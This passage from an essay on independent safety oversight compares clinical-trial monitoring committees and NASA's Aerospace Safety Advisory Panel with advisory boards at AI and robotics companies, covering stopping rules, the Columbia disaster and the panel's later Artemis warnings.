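One reason is that the committee knows more than the people it advises. *Ceftolozane-tazobactam versus meropenem for definitive treatment of bloodstream infection* describes an antibiotic trial in which the committee can see results for each treatment group and the investigators cannot. If the committee reports that one treatment is clearly harmful, the investigators have no figures of their own to dispute it. An AI company's advisory board is usually in the opposite position, because managers have all the data and show members some of it.

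Sponsors also agree in advance on what would justify stopping a trial. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is the protocol of a trial that adds drug treatment before and after an operation for cancer that has spread within the abdomen. After 80 patients, the trial ends if fewer than half of the experimental group have had the complete operation, or if the rate of major complications is at least 20% higher in that group. In a trial of treatment for severe lung failure, the criterion for harm was a higher death rate within 28 days, with a gap so large that chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01), according to *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Trial*.

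Such a rule is easier to agree on before anyone knows the results. If the results are bad, a sponsor that has spent years on a treatment will find reasons to continue, and a threshold in the protocol makes those reasons harder to defend.

Refusing the monitoring committee's advice would also attract attention. In the abdominal cancer trial, a steering committee of the researchers makes the final decision, but it sends the monitoring committee's reports to an ethics committee and must say when it has not followed the advice. Other bodies can also overrule the sponsor. *Evaluating early administration of the hydroxymethylglutaryl-CoA reductase inhibitor simvastatin*, the protocol of a British trial on preventing delirium in intensive care, allows the ethics committee or the medicines regulator to stop the trial. A sponsor that rejected a well-founded warning could therefore be ordered to stop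 anyway, and would have to explain the delay.

Monitoring committees can also recommend stopping only part of a trial, which is easier to accept than a demand to abandon the whole project. In May 2022, the committee for RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, had safety concerns about higher doses of corticosteroids. It recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients who needed no oxygen or only simple oxygen, but encouraged it to continue enrolling those on ventilators. The trial kept recruiting ventilated patients until its funding ended in March 2024, according to *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*.

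Agreed stopping rules would also work well for products that a company releases in stages. Before starting a trial in one city, a robotics company could promise to withdraw its delivery robots if pedestrians had to jump out of their way more than a set number of times per thousand trips. Its advisory board could receive the incident reports directly, and the company could promise to tell a regulator or auditor whenever it rejected the board's advice to stop. The company would have to put that promise in a contract, because an AI company's advisory board normally has no ethics committee to report to.

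Stopping rules work less well for rare disasters. If human truck drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, driverless trucks would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that they were safer, since equally dangerous trucks would have a 5% chance of going that far without one. Aurora's trucks had covered only a tiny fraction of that distance around the time of their launch. A useful rule would have to count more common events, such as emergency braking or near misses, and the board would have to trust that these predict deaths. For an AI model that might help someone build a weapon, it might not be possible to observe even the near misses.

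Clinical trials also compare patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't. A company that releases a chatbot to everyone at once has no comparison group, so its board may see thousands of reports of distressed users and be unable to tell how many of those users the chatbot made worse.

Ending a study of a product already on the market does not end the product's use. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model for observational, retrospective drug safety* describes a committee that oversaw a study of thyroid cancer cases and drugs already on sale. Advising that the study stop for safety made no sense, and a worrying result might have been a reason to continue it. The committee could instead recommend reporting to the FDA earlier than planned. A board that monitors an AI product after its release could make a similar recommendation if a regulator were ready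 to receive the report.

### NASA's safety panel

In some ways NASA resembles a robotics company more than the FDA does, because it flies the vehicles whose safety it judges and does so under budget and schedule pressure. Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a ground-test fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel was to review safety studies and operations plans, and to examine procedures and management policies that contribute to risk. The *2008 ASAP Annual Report* quotes its formal remit, which covers the studies and plans "referred to it".

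The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts aboard. Foam from its fuel tank had struck it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described the panel as "independent, but often not very influential".

In March 1995 a different group of outside advisers, led by the former flight director Christopher Kraft, had called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". They recommended handing more of its operation to a single contractor, with considerably less NASA oversight, and thought this would save money without reducing safety. Two months later the safety panel objected that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps", but NASA's leaders accepted the Kraft group's advice.

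This case shows why compliance with advice is a poor measure of success. NASA had two sets of independent advisers and chose the one that promised to cut costs. A researcher who counted Kraft's report would record that NASA had followed outside advice on a major safety question. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the changes of the mid-1990s left an already troubled safety system weaker and more complicated, and NASA never achieved the expected savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year.

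The panel's own judgement was not always better. In November 1996, as the new contract took effect, it reviewed the changes and found they had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the desire to reduce costs was eroding the shuttle programme's ability to manage risk. If NASA had relied on the panel's 1996 review, expert advice would have falsely reassured it.

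The panel's legal mandate did not protect its members from removal. After the panel warned that the shuttle faced safety problems without more money, NASA removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants, according to a New York Times report summarised in Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa*. Some of those removed saw this as an attempt to suppress criticism, and another member, retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, quit in protest. NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger and more skilled people. The Independent's *Sacked safety experts turn on Nasa over cuts* reported that the panel had warned several times in the year before the accident that budget pressure was delaying safety improvements.

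NASA's entire Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned in September 2003, a few weeks after the investigators published their report. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003) reported that 11 members and consultants left, while CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* reported nine members and two staff. Unlike Axon's advisers, the panel was not trying to stop a particular product. Its chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that leaving would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the panel".

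People disagreed about what had gone wrong. McCarty said the panel had recommended making each flight's safety officer more independent of flight managers, and that NASA was not receptive. Ralph Hall, a member of Congress, said in a statement quoted by NASA Watch that the panel's advice "has rarely been heeded". But members of the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the panel had failed to spot signs of danger. Both criticisms have some support. More influence would have helped in 1995, when NASA rejected the panel's warning, but not in 1996, when the panel missed the growing problem.

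The investigators recommended creating an independent engineering authority inside NASA rather than a stronger advisory panel. The authority would have its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. It would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. One of the investigators' models was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the US Air Force with a technical staff of 2,200. Rockets in that programme failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The checks may not explain all of the difference, because the two groups may have flown different rockets on different missions.

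NASA rebuilt the panel. According to Flight International, the nine new members included no current or former NASA employees and could set their own agenda. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* states that Congress also required an annual report to both NASA's administrator and Congress, which controls NASA's budget. A private company's board could report to the directors or to shareholders, but neither has the same reasons as Congress to care about public safety.

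The panel now criticises NASA's plans openly and in detail. In its February 2026 annual report, it described Artemis III, then planned as the first crewed Moon landing since 1972, as high risk. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*, the mission depended on too many things that nobody had done before, including refuelling SpaceX's lander in space. The panel urged NASA to rebalance the mission's objectives.

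NASA had already scheduled a press conference on the future of the Artemis programme for two days after the panel's report came out. Even if NASA had announced exactly what the panel wanted, the report itself could hardly have been the cause, because two days is too short to redesign a Moon mission. The panel's earlier reports might have been the cause, since they raised many of the same concerns. In October the panel was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for a landing on Artemis IV, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Because that advice is public and comes before the flight, outsiders will be able to compare it with what NASA does.
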